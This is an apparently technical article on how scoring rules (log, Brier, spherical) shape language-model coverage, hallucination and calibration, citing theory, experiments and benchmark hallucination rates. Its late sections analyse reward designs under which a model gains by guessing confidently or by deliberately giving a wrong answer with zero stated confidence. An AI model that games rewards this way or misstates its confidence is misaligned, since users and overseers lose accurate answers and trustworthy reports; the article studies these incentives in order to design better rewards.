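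The proof starts from the fact that training selects the model with the highest total log score on the examples, so the selected model must score at least as high as the true distribution. Suppose the model fails to cover k of the examples at level N. On each of these, its log score is at least log N below that of the true distribution, so it must make up about k log N on the other examples. It can do this only by luck, because no model scores higher than the true distribution on average. The average of p/q over real responses is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality a given model's total lead in log score over the true distribution exceeds t with probability at most e⁻ᵗ. Chen and colleagues use a version of this limit that holds for the whole class at once and caps the loss on each example at a constant. Dividing the largest plausible lead from luck by log N limits k and gives the first term.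 The second term comes from extending the result from the training examples to new ones.

The argument depends on the logarithm at the step where each uncovered response adds log N to the model's loss. A bounded score penalizes a response that the model makes a million times too unlikely hardly more than one it makes a hundred times too unlikely, so the same argument gives no improvement as N grows. Suppose the next token is one of 10,000 equally likely surnames, and a model gives 1,000 of them a thousandth of their true probability. It fails to cover 10% of the data at N = 1,000. Its log regret is 0.60, but its Brier regret is only 0.000011, about the same as for a forecast of 50.2% heads for a fair coin.

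This shows that a model can have low Brier regret despite poor coverage, but not that training a language model with the Brier score would lead to poor coverage. No published experiment seems to have measured the coverage of language models trained this way.

Log loss has a weakness here too, because the theorem assumes that the class includes the true distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the model with the best log loss can have the worse coverage. A numerical version of their construction has two equally likely answers to every prompt:

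- Model A gives one answer 0.45 instead of 0.5, except on a rare type of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the data, where it is exactly right.
- Model B is exactly right except on the rare prompts, where it gives one answer 0.0005 instead of 0.5.

Model B has the lower log regret, 0.0031 against 0.0050, although it gives half of the answers to the rare prompts probabilities that are 1,000 times too low. Its advantage is larger under the Brier score, 0.0005 against 0.0050.

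The theorem also assumes that training finds the best model in the class, but real training takes gradient steps. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same simple class of models, plain stochastic gradient descent can lose the protection against length and that rescaling the gradients restores it. They speculate that Adam, which also rescales gradients, may have a similar benefit.

### Sampling many answers and reinforcement learning

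Developers often have a way to check answers, such as running a program or comparing a number with the known solution. They can then use Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best. If a correct answer has probability p, the chance of drawing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 100 samples, that chance is nearly 100% when p is 0.1, but only about 1% when p is 0.0001.

Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is sufficient and, in a worst-case sense, necessary for Best-of-N to work. For any source of good answers, let Cov_M be the fraction of them that the model fails to cover at level M. If Cov_M is at most half, then 2M log(1/ε) samples bring the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within Cov_M + ε of the source's own. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 samples. Conversely, for any model and any N, there is a task on which Best-of-N falls short of the source's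 average reward by at least half of Cov_2N. The pretraining result helps with a task only if the training data contains good answers to it often enough.

Reinforcement learning depends on sampling in a similar way. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient estimated by the basic algorithm REINFORCE is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. A model that almost never answers correctly therefore gets almost no training signal.

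A model that starts reinforcement learning with good coverage can lose it during training. Huang and colleagues construct a task with several levels of reward in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. REINFORCE nevertheless drives that answer's probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising, because probability moves to other answers that also earn some reward. Progress then stalls for a very long time. A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent this, but regularly updating the penalty to compare against the latest model does. Poor coverage after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that pretraining failed to provide good coverage.

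### When lower log loss brought worse coverage

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers that had to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes. Most layers had a single node that led onwards, but two layers had two such nodes, so each graph had four valid paths. The training data showed one path per graph. In 90% of the graphs, a rule based on odd and even numbers determined which one, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. Each graph contained a clue to which rule applied, but it was too complicated for the models to learn in the time available.

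The model first trained on a mixture in which both rules were equally common, together with graphs whose paths were random. It then trained for 50,000 more steps on the 90/10 mixture. The KL divergence fell steadily during these steps, but coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model moved probability from the rarer rule to the common one. For large N, the coverage profile was a better predictor than the KL divergence of how often at least one of N attempts matched the path in the data.

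A simpler version of the task, with a single choice between two paths, shows how this can happen:

| | Each path 50% | Common path 90%, rare path 10% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Share of data uncovered at N = 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Right on one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Right at least once in 5 attempts | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Right at least once in 20 attempts | over 99.9% | 98.8% |

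The forecast in the right-hand column has the lowest possible log loss for a model that can't read the clue. It is much better for a single attempt but slightly worse for five or twenty attempts. Switching to the Brier or spherical score wouldn't help, because every strictly proper rule has the same optimum here.

Chen and colleagues propose choosing a checkpoint for repeated sampling with a tournament instead of the usual comparison of losses. They compare each checkpoint with every rival and measure the share of held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. They then select the checkpoint whose largest share against any rival is smallest. In the graph experiment, this method selected better checkpoints than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

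A separate experiment varied the length of the paths, using graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs there was only one path, while 5% required a rule that the model could not learn and 1% had random paths. By the end of training, the KL divergence had grown in proportion to length, but the coverage profile was about the same for all three lengths. Guessing on the graphs with the unlearnable rule would produce this result. If half the layers in those graphs offer two choices and the model guesses each time, they add 0.14 to the KL divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24. At N = 10, they add 5 percentage points to the coverage profile in both cases.

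### More spread does not always mean better coverage

A model can spread its probability widely and still give too little to the answers that matter. In the spelling example, the log-loss forecast is more spread out than the true distribution but gives the British documents less than a third of their true share.

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the spread of forecasts by changing the pretraining loss. The researchers trained models with up to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on 100 billion more with a larger share of reasoning text. One version of the loss concentrated the forecasts by multiplying the usual gradient by a factor that depends on the observed token's probability. Another made them flatter. By Bernardo's theorem, neither loss is proper, since both depend only on the observed token's probability but are not logarithmic.

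All versions reached similar perplexity. With 1 billion parameters, the sharper version had no overall advantage over ordinary log loss, averaging 31.4 on the tests compared with 31.6. Among the larger models, the sharper versions did better on mathematics and programming, even when a problem counted as solved if one of 64 attempts was correct. They also did better than the flatter versions after reinforcement learning, during which the flatter versions quickly lost their extra entropy. Wu and colleagues drew these samples at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.95, which already sharpens the forecasts and removes part of the tail. Even so, their results are evidence against the idea that flatter forecasts are always the better starting point.

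Fine-tuning can narrow coverage even with log loss. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that repeated passes over a set of mathematics problems lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. Like the old image classifiers, the model had become overconfident. Only some of its highly confident answers were correct, and extra attempts tended to repeat the same mistakes.

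### Distillation with forward and reverse KL

Distillation allows a direct comparison of forward and reverse KL, because a teacher model can compute its probability for any text. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classifies pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and standard distillation as forward KL. It classifies on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and the teacher scores them, as reverse KL.

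Reverse KL can't be used for pretraining on raw text, because it requires the probability that the source of the text would assign to the model's own output, and a corpus doesn't contain that information.

In earlier work on distillation, *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) argued that a small student trained with forward KL may spread its probability so widely that it matches none of the teacher's peaks, while one trained with reverse KL may learn only a few of them. The paper compared both directions of KL with two symmetric measures, the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. On a task that turns data records into sentences, the students scored 46.2 BLEU with forward KL, 45.6 with reverse KL, 46.9 with Jensen–Shannon and 47.0 with total variation.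 These differences are small, and BLEU measures similarity to reference texts, so it is weak evidence of how many kinds of answer a student can give.

Zucchet and Linderman measured entropy instead, in the Qwen3 experiment where reverse KL made students more certain. On-policy distillation usually combines reverse KL with training on the student's own answers, so either could have caused its loss of variety. But training on the student's own answers gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, so reverse KL caused the drop in variety.

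Their toy model shows that reverse KL doesn't always have this effect. When the student had too many contexts to learn, or when the teacher's own forecasts were very spread out, reverse KL also produced students with higher entropy than the teacher. To see how limited capacity can do this, suppose a student has to give the same forecast in two equally common contexts. In one, the teacher gives *Paris* 0.89, *Tokyo* 0.01 and *the* 0.10, and in the other the probabilities of *Paris* and *Tokyo* are swapped. Under forward KL, the student's best forecast is the average of the teacher's two, or 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Under reverse KL, it is proportional to the square root of the product of the teacher's two probabilities for each word, or about 0.33, 0.33 and 0.35. The word *the* gets the most probability because it is the only one that is reasonably likely in both contexts. The teacher's entropy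 is 0.38, compared with 0.95 for the forward-KL student and 1.10 for the reverse-KL student.

The choice of KL direction mattered most in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees feedback on the task. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct this way on multiple-choice chemistry questions, updating the teacher as the student learned. The feedback made the teacher more certain than the student, reverse KL sharpened the student's predictions further, and this sharpening carried over to the next teacher. Entropy collapsed with reverse KL but stayed stable with a measure halfway between the two directions. Among the settings that avoided collapse, performance differed by only a few percentage points.

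## Whether log loss causes hallucination

Log loss heavily penalizes omissions, which pushes a model to give some probability to every kind of text. Such a model will also give some to plausible texts that are false, so log loss is an obvious candidate for the cause of hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on how often a base model writes errors, even when its training data contain none, and conclude that such errors arise naturally from minimizing log loss. But their argument uses log loss at only one step, and a model trained with another strictly proper rule would have reason to make many of the same errors.

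### Judging texts and writing them

A softmax gives every string a positive probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a model that does this must sometimes write a false string. This is true under any training rule, so the useful question is how often it happens.

To answer it, Kalai and colleagues compare writing texts with judging them. They divide plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data come only from V. In the judging task, called Is-It-Valid, half of the texts come from the same source as the training data and half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this task without further training. It accepts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The model's performance at judging then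 limits its performance at writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a text sampled from the model is an error. The quantity δ measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the share of the model's texts that are above the threshold and the share of real texts that are above it.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Each error that the model accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The model rejects valid texts whose probability is at or below the threshold. If these make up a fraction b of real texts, they add b/2 to the misclassification rate, and the model writes texts at or below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability,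 since there are no more than |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so the rest must come from errors.

For example, suppose half of all texts are the same copyright notice, and each of the others states the birthday of one of 500 equally common people. The model has learned the notice and 400 of the birthdays. It gives statements about the other 100 people the right total probability, 10%, but spreads it evenly over those people and all 365 dates. There are 182,000 possible errors, so the threshold is about 0.0000055. The model gives each statement about an unfamiliar person a probability of 0.0000027, so it rejects all of them, including the true ones. Those true statements are 10% of real texts, so they are 5% of the test. Since δ is zero and |V|/|E| is 0.3%, the error rate must be at least 9.7%. The actual rate is just under 10%, because a random date is occasionally right.

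The bound is useful only when errors greatly outnumber valid texts. A true-or-false question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right side can't be above zero.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues also show how to estimate a model's ignorance from its training data when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random, and that every training text either gives that answer or says "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once. If there are N training examples, the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

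error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20% and N is 100 million, the bound is 18.0% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, or at most 20.1% in this case.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how many facts are missing from the training data. If we remove one training example at random, the singleton rate is the chance that no other example answers the same question. It is also approximately the chance that the training data doesn't answer a new example's question. Alan Turing devised this method of estimation, and Good published it in 1953. The errors therefore concern people whose birthdays the training data never gave, and needn't concern the singletons, which a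 model can memorize.

Other errors come from models too limited for their task. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun that determines the answer came earlier. If both are equally common and only the matching one counts as valid, the model must be wrong at least half the time. For questions with exactly one valid answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that has no δ in it, so it applies to both calibrated and miscalibrated models. They suggest that miscounted letters have a similar cause. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

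### Why log loss keeps δ small

The Is-It-Valid bound holds for any model, however its developers trained it. A model that only copies random training texts makes no errors, and neither does one that always answers "I don't know". The bound allows this because δ is large for both models. Log loss is the argument's reason to expect a small δ after pretraining.

Let A be the set of texts above the threshold, P the model's total probability for them, and Q the true total. Multiply the model's probability for every text in A by s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The expected log loss becomes

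L(s) = −Σₓ q(x) log p(x) − Q log s + log(1 − P + sP)

and its derivative at s = 1 is

P − Q

The size of this derivative is δ. If the model puts 99% of its probability on texts in A when only 90% of real texts are in A, a small decrease in s reduces the loss. So if the model can adjust s and training has reached a point where no small change reduces the loss, δ must be zero, though the model's KL divergence from the true distribution can still be large.

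This argument, like the earlier one about easy improvements, also applies to next-token training because the log losses of the tokens sum to the log loss of the whole text. Kalai and colleagues note that, by the same argument, a base model that never made errors would have to be miscalibrated.

### Rescaling under the Brier score

The paper does not consider other scoring rules, but we can repeat the step for a Brier loss on whole texts, −2 Σₓ q(x)p(x) + Σₓ p(x)². The same rescaling changes each probability at the rate p(x)(1[x ∈ A] − P), where the bracket 1[x ∈ A] is 1 for texts above the threshold and 0 for the rest. The derivative at s = 1 is

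2 Σₓ (p(x) − q(x)) p(x) (1[x ∈ A] − P)

This must be zero at an optimum, but it no longer equals the difference between P and Q, because the extra factor p(x) weights each text's error by the model's probability for that text. A tiny error on one common text can therefore cancel a large total error spread over many rare ones.

The birthday example shows how extreme this can get if we compare the calibrated model with a cautious one that nearly always gives birthdays it has learned.

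| | Calibrated model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the copyright notice | 0.5 | 0.4998 |
| Total for the 400 known birthdays | 0.4 | 0.4902 |
| Total for the 100 unknown birthdays | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| δ | 0 | 0.09 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Actual error rate | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Extra log loss | 0 | 0.149 |
| Extra Brier loss | 0 | 0.00002 |

The cautious model's derivative is 0.09 under log loss. Under the Brier score it rounds to zero, because the slight shortfall on the notice offsets the large excess on the known birthdays. A different adjustment would improve the model's Brier score, but only very slightly. The model's extra log loss is about the same as that from forecasting a 75% chance of heads for a fair coin, whereas its extra Brier loss matches that from forecasting 50.3%.

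This doesn't imply that a model trained on whole texts with the Brier score would hallucinate less. Because the score puts little pressure on rare facts, δ can be large, which permits a low error rate but doesn't guarantee one. The model could instead give unknown birthdays too much probability, which also raises δ but increases the errors. It might also learn fewer facts, since each one improves the score so little, and its misclassification rate would then rise.

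Nor does the result carry over to scoring each token separately, which is the only practical way to train with the Brier score. Suppose a question asks for the birthday of someone unfamiliar, and both "unknown" and each date are single tokens. Write k for the true frequency of "unknown" in such contexts and r for the model's probability of it, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the dates. As long as "unknown" is above the threshold and the dates are below it, the derivatives for this question are

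log loss: r − k

Brier score: 2(1 + 1/365) r(1 − r)(r − k)

Unless r is 0 or 1, both are zero only when r equals k. The many possible dates don't hide the error here, because the Brier score compares "unknown" with the dates within a single forecast. The factor r(1 − r) still weakens the push when the model rarely answers "unknown", so a model trained this way might take longer to learn how often to give that answer.

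### An unknown birthday

When the training text always gives a date, all three rules favor guessing. Suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday and each date is equally likely. The table shows the expected scores for four forecasts and how often the model would state a false date if it sampled its answer from each.

| Forecast | Log score | Brier score | Spherical score | False date |
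|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 365 dates equally likely | −5.90 | 0.003 | 0.052 | 99.7% |
| Half "I don't know", half spread over the dates | −6.59 | −0.248 | 0.003 | 49.9% |
| One date for certain | −∞ | −0.995 | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| "I don't know" for certain | −∞ | −1 | 0 | 0% |

The uniform forecast has the best score under every rule, although it leads to a false date almost every time. The only forecast that never leads to a false date has the worst score, or ties for the worst. The uniform forecast is a sound prediction of the next token. The falsehood appears when the model samples from that forecast and plainly states a date to which it gave a probability of 1 in 365.

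The best forecast changes only if the data change. If 30% of the texts about such people say that the birthday is unknown, the best forecast under every strictly proper rule gives "unknown" 30% and divides the other 70% among the dates. But that 30% reflects how often the writers didn't know the birthday or chose to say so. People who write down a birthday have usually looked it up, so a corpus contains few examples of "I don't know" where the model lacks the information.

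Models trained with any of these rules also learn mistakes from the corpus, but the Is-It-Valid bound doesn't count these errors because it assumes that all the training data are valid.

### Breadth against validity

In a separate line of theory that uses no scoring rule, researchers have found a conflict between avoiding errors and covering a language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied a game in which an adversary chooses a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. An algorithm must keep producing new strings and, from some point on, produce only valid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can do this even in cases where no algorithm can work out which language the adversary chose. Their algorithm succeeds by restricting itself to narrower and narrower sets, so it may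 end up producing only a small part of the language.

Suppose the strings are integers, and the language contains either all of them or only those from some unknown starting point upwards. If the lowest number revealed so far is −5, an algorithm that stays above −5 produces only valid numbers in both cases. But if the language contains all the integers, the algorithm always leaves out infinitely many. If it goes below −5 to cover them, it may produce invalid numbers, because any finite set of examples is consistent with both cases.

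Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that no generator in a large class can be both valid and broad when the examples can't identify the language. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar negative results. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), concluded that validity and breadth conflict under every formal definition of breadth in that earlier work.

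Those definitions treat breadth as something a generator either has or lacks. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) instead measures how dense the generator's output is in the true language, allowing for partial breadth, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues this work with two different notions of density. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows some errors. It proves that for every hallucination rate, there is a collection of languages for which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one, and it proves a similar result for combinations of error rate and density. It leaves open when a generator can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

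These theorems concern worst cases, so they can't predict the error rate of a real model. But they are evidence against blaming log loss alone, because the conflict remains in a setting without probabilities or training losses. The same conflict appears when the calibrated model in the birthday example writes freely. At temperature 0.5, which squares its probabilities, its error rate falls from 10% to about 0.0001%, but 99.8% of its output is then the copyright notice. The lower temperature doesn't help when someone asks for the birthday of one of the 100 unfamiliar people, because squaring equal probabilities leaves them equal.

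One way to achieve both validity and breadth is to give the generator more than valid examples. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* examines what extra information would make this possible. Post-training supplies some, because developers can mark answers as wrong, while a pretraining corpus mostly contains what people wrote.

### Tests with controlled facts

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word or name from the one before, on 10,000 short records of films. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum hallucination rate the theory predicts, so a rate well below 100% doesn't contradict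 the theory.

They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some training examples twice. Duplicating about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. This fits the role of δ in the bound, because the extra copies shifted probability towards facts the models had already seen.

The results for transformers were less consistent. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older models on 10,000 invented biographies. In one test, T5-Small saw 28% of the facts only once, and 5% of the examples were given ten times the usual weight late in training. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while errors on direct questions stayed roughly where they were before the change. Without the extra weight, those errors kept falling slowly, but hallucination stayed higher. For two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current language models, adding the extra weight late in training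 increased hallucination, but adding it early reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%.

Miscalibration therefore does not reliably reduce errors. Miscalibration in either direction reduces the lower bound on the error rate, but the error rate itself falls only if probability moves to true statements. Miao and Kearns also warn that repeating facts in training may make a model bring them up too often.

All of the transformers in this experiment were trained with log loss, so it tests whether rare facts and miscalibration affect hallucination, but not whether a different scoring rule would. Shao and colleagues judged their Brier and spherical models mainly by similarity to reference texts. None of these studies measured hallucination in a language model pretrained with a rule other than log loss. A researcher could do this with the invented biographies by training the same model from scratch under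 each rule and counting the false statements. The researcher would also need to check how many facts each model had learned, since a model can avoid false statements by repeating a few familiar facts.

### How often current models guess

The assistants that people use differ greatly in how often they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge for the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model may decline to answer. The company's page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

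wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran with their effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, at maximum.

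A high rate doesn't always mean many false answers, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, and the figures marked "about" are calculated using that score.

| Model and effort setting | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
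|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to guess more readily than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers because it has more knowledge. Size and knowledge don't determine how readily a model guesses, though, since the small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%, close to that of Google's best models.

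Differences this large suggest that what happens after pretraining affects guessing more than the choice of scoring rule does. If all of these developers pretrained with log loss, as is standard, the rule can't explain why one model guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer and another on 59%. However, the developers haven't all published their pretraining losses, and their models also differ in data, size and design.

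Comparisons within one model family avoid some of these problems. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort in October and is 4% at medium effort in the current listing. Changing the effort setting doesn't require new pretraining, so if Google didn't update the model between the two tests, how often it guessed changed with no change in the pretraining loss. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this earlier case is less clear because Google may have changed the base model as well as the post-training.

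Kalai and colleagues separately argue that models still guess after post-training because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave none, and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who selects models by their scores on such tests will favor models that guess, regardless of the scoring rule used in pretraining.

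## Whether the choice of rule affects honesty

A model that states a guessed birthday as fact seems dishonest, even if its next-token probabilities are exactly right. "Honest" can describe a forecast, a statement or a report of confidence. A forecast of text is honest if it gives the probabilities the forecaster holds. A statement about the world is honest if the speaker believes it. For a model, we can ask whether what it has learned supports the statement. A report of confidence is honest if it matches the speaker's chance of being right.

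A proper rule applied to text rewards only honest forecasts of the text, whether or not what the text says is true. Suppose 60% of the texts that mention a goldfish's memory say it lasts a few seconds, which is a myth, and 40% say it lasts months. A forecast of 60% and 40% has zero regret under every proper rule. A model that gave the myth only 10% would be more accurate about goldfish but would forecast the text worse, with a log regret of 0.75 and a Brier regret of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues note that language models repeat errors from their training data, and that post-training reduces some of them, such as conspiracy theories. Switching to another proper rule in pretraining wouldn't help, because pretraining compares forecasts only with text, not with the facts.

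### The case for looking at post-training

Many researchers therefore think that honesty depends on what developers score after pretraining. Developers can grade an answer as right or wrong only at that stage, which makes the reward depend on the truth. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining however small p is. For example, a random guess at an unfamiliar person's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than an honest "I don't know" earns.

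The same grading affects which models developers prefer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

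Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when the model's confidence p is above the target t, so the model should answer only then. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust how cautious it is. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to compromise, because larger penalties call for more caution.

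Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on questions that stated the scoring rule. The models abstained more often when the confidence target was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always saying "I don't know". This suggests that developers also need to train models on such rules.

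### From confidence targets to scoring rules

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with confidence targets. They first gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a random target with each mathematics problem and rewarded it according to that target. This failed to make the model's refusals depend much on the target, and the model refused too often even at a target of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

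They then asked the model to state a confidence c with each answer and averaged the reward over all targets, treating the model as abstaining whenever the target was above c. To keep the penalties finite, they rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. If all targets are equally likely, the targets below c add c to the average reward for a right answer and subtract c for a wrong one. The targets above c add

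∫ (2t − 1) dt, from t = c to t = 1, which equals c − c²

A right answer therefore earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c². This is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the answer is right, plus one point if the answer is right.

Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each target t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasizes targets near 0 and 1 and produces a log score. The same weights distinguish the two rules on rare tokens. Choosing a scoring rule for stated confidence therefore means choosing which confidence targets get the most weight.

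A rule with a single confidence target is proper but not strictly proper. With a target of 75%, a model gets the same score whether its confidence is 80% or 99%. This may be why abstention rewards do little for calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model that earned half a point for abstaining, and its stated confidence still had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for a model trained with a Brier reward.

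### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues arrived at the Brier reward independently of confidence targets, by adding a Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. It then earns

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

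wrong answer: −c²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

Whichever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected score by stating confidence p, the probability that the answer is right. Its expected score is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

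The log score breaks this link between honesty and effort. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + log c and a wrong one earns log(1 − c). The best confidence is still p, but the expected reward is now

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

When a model tries to answer correctly and honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. This is negative unless p is at least about 65%. The model can always get exactly zero instead by writing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

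| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Under a log score, an uncertain answer loses points even when the model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. The model can avoid this loss by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting no confidence in it.

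### Why more weight on correctness isn't a complete fix

A developer could give λ points instead of one for a right answer. The expected reward with the log score is then λp minus the entropy, and the break-even chance falls from 65% to 31% when λ is 2 and to 1.8% when λ is 5. It never reaches zero, and for large λ it is about e^(1−λ), because the entropy is about p(1 + log(1/p)) when p is small. Raising λ also makes honest confidence a smaller part of the total reward.

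To see when a rule avoids the problem, ask how the expected reward changes if the model finds a slightly better answer and adjusts its confidence to match. It changes at a rate equal to the difference between what a right answer and a wrong answer earn at that confidence:

Brier score: [1 − (1 − p)²] + p² = 2p

log score: 1 + log(p/(1 − p))

When a model earns one point for a correct answer plus a Brier score for its stated confidence p, a correct answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same p, so choosing an answer more likely to be correct never lowers the expected reward. With the log score, the difference between the two rewards falls without limit as p approaches zero. Damani and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper rule, some finite weight λ on correctness keeps this difference from going negative. The spherical score is also bounded, and a weight of one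 is enough for it.

A bounded rule still needs the right weight. If a developer doubles the Brier part but keeps the reward for correctness at one point, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p, the chance of being right, is below 50%. The rule doesn't have to be bounded everywhere, though. An unlimited penalty for a right answer given with almost no confidence creates a reason to fail on purpose, but an unlimited penalty for a confident wrong answer does not. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a right answer with stated confidence c earns c and a wrong one earns c + log(1 − c). This rule is strictly proper, and its expected reward always rises with p.

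### What the rewards did in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. The table also shows averages over six other datasets that the models had not trained on.

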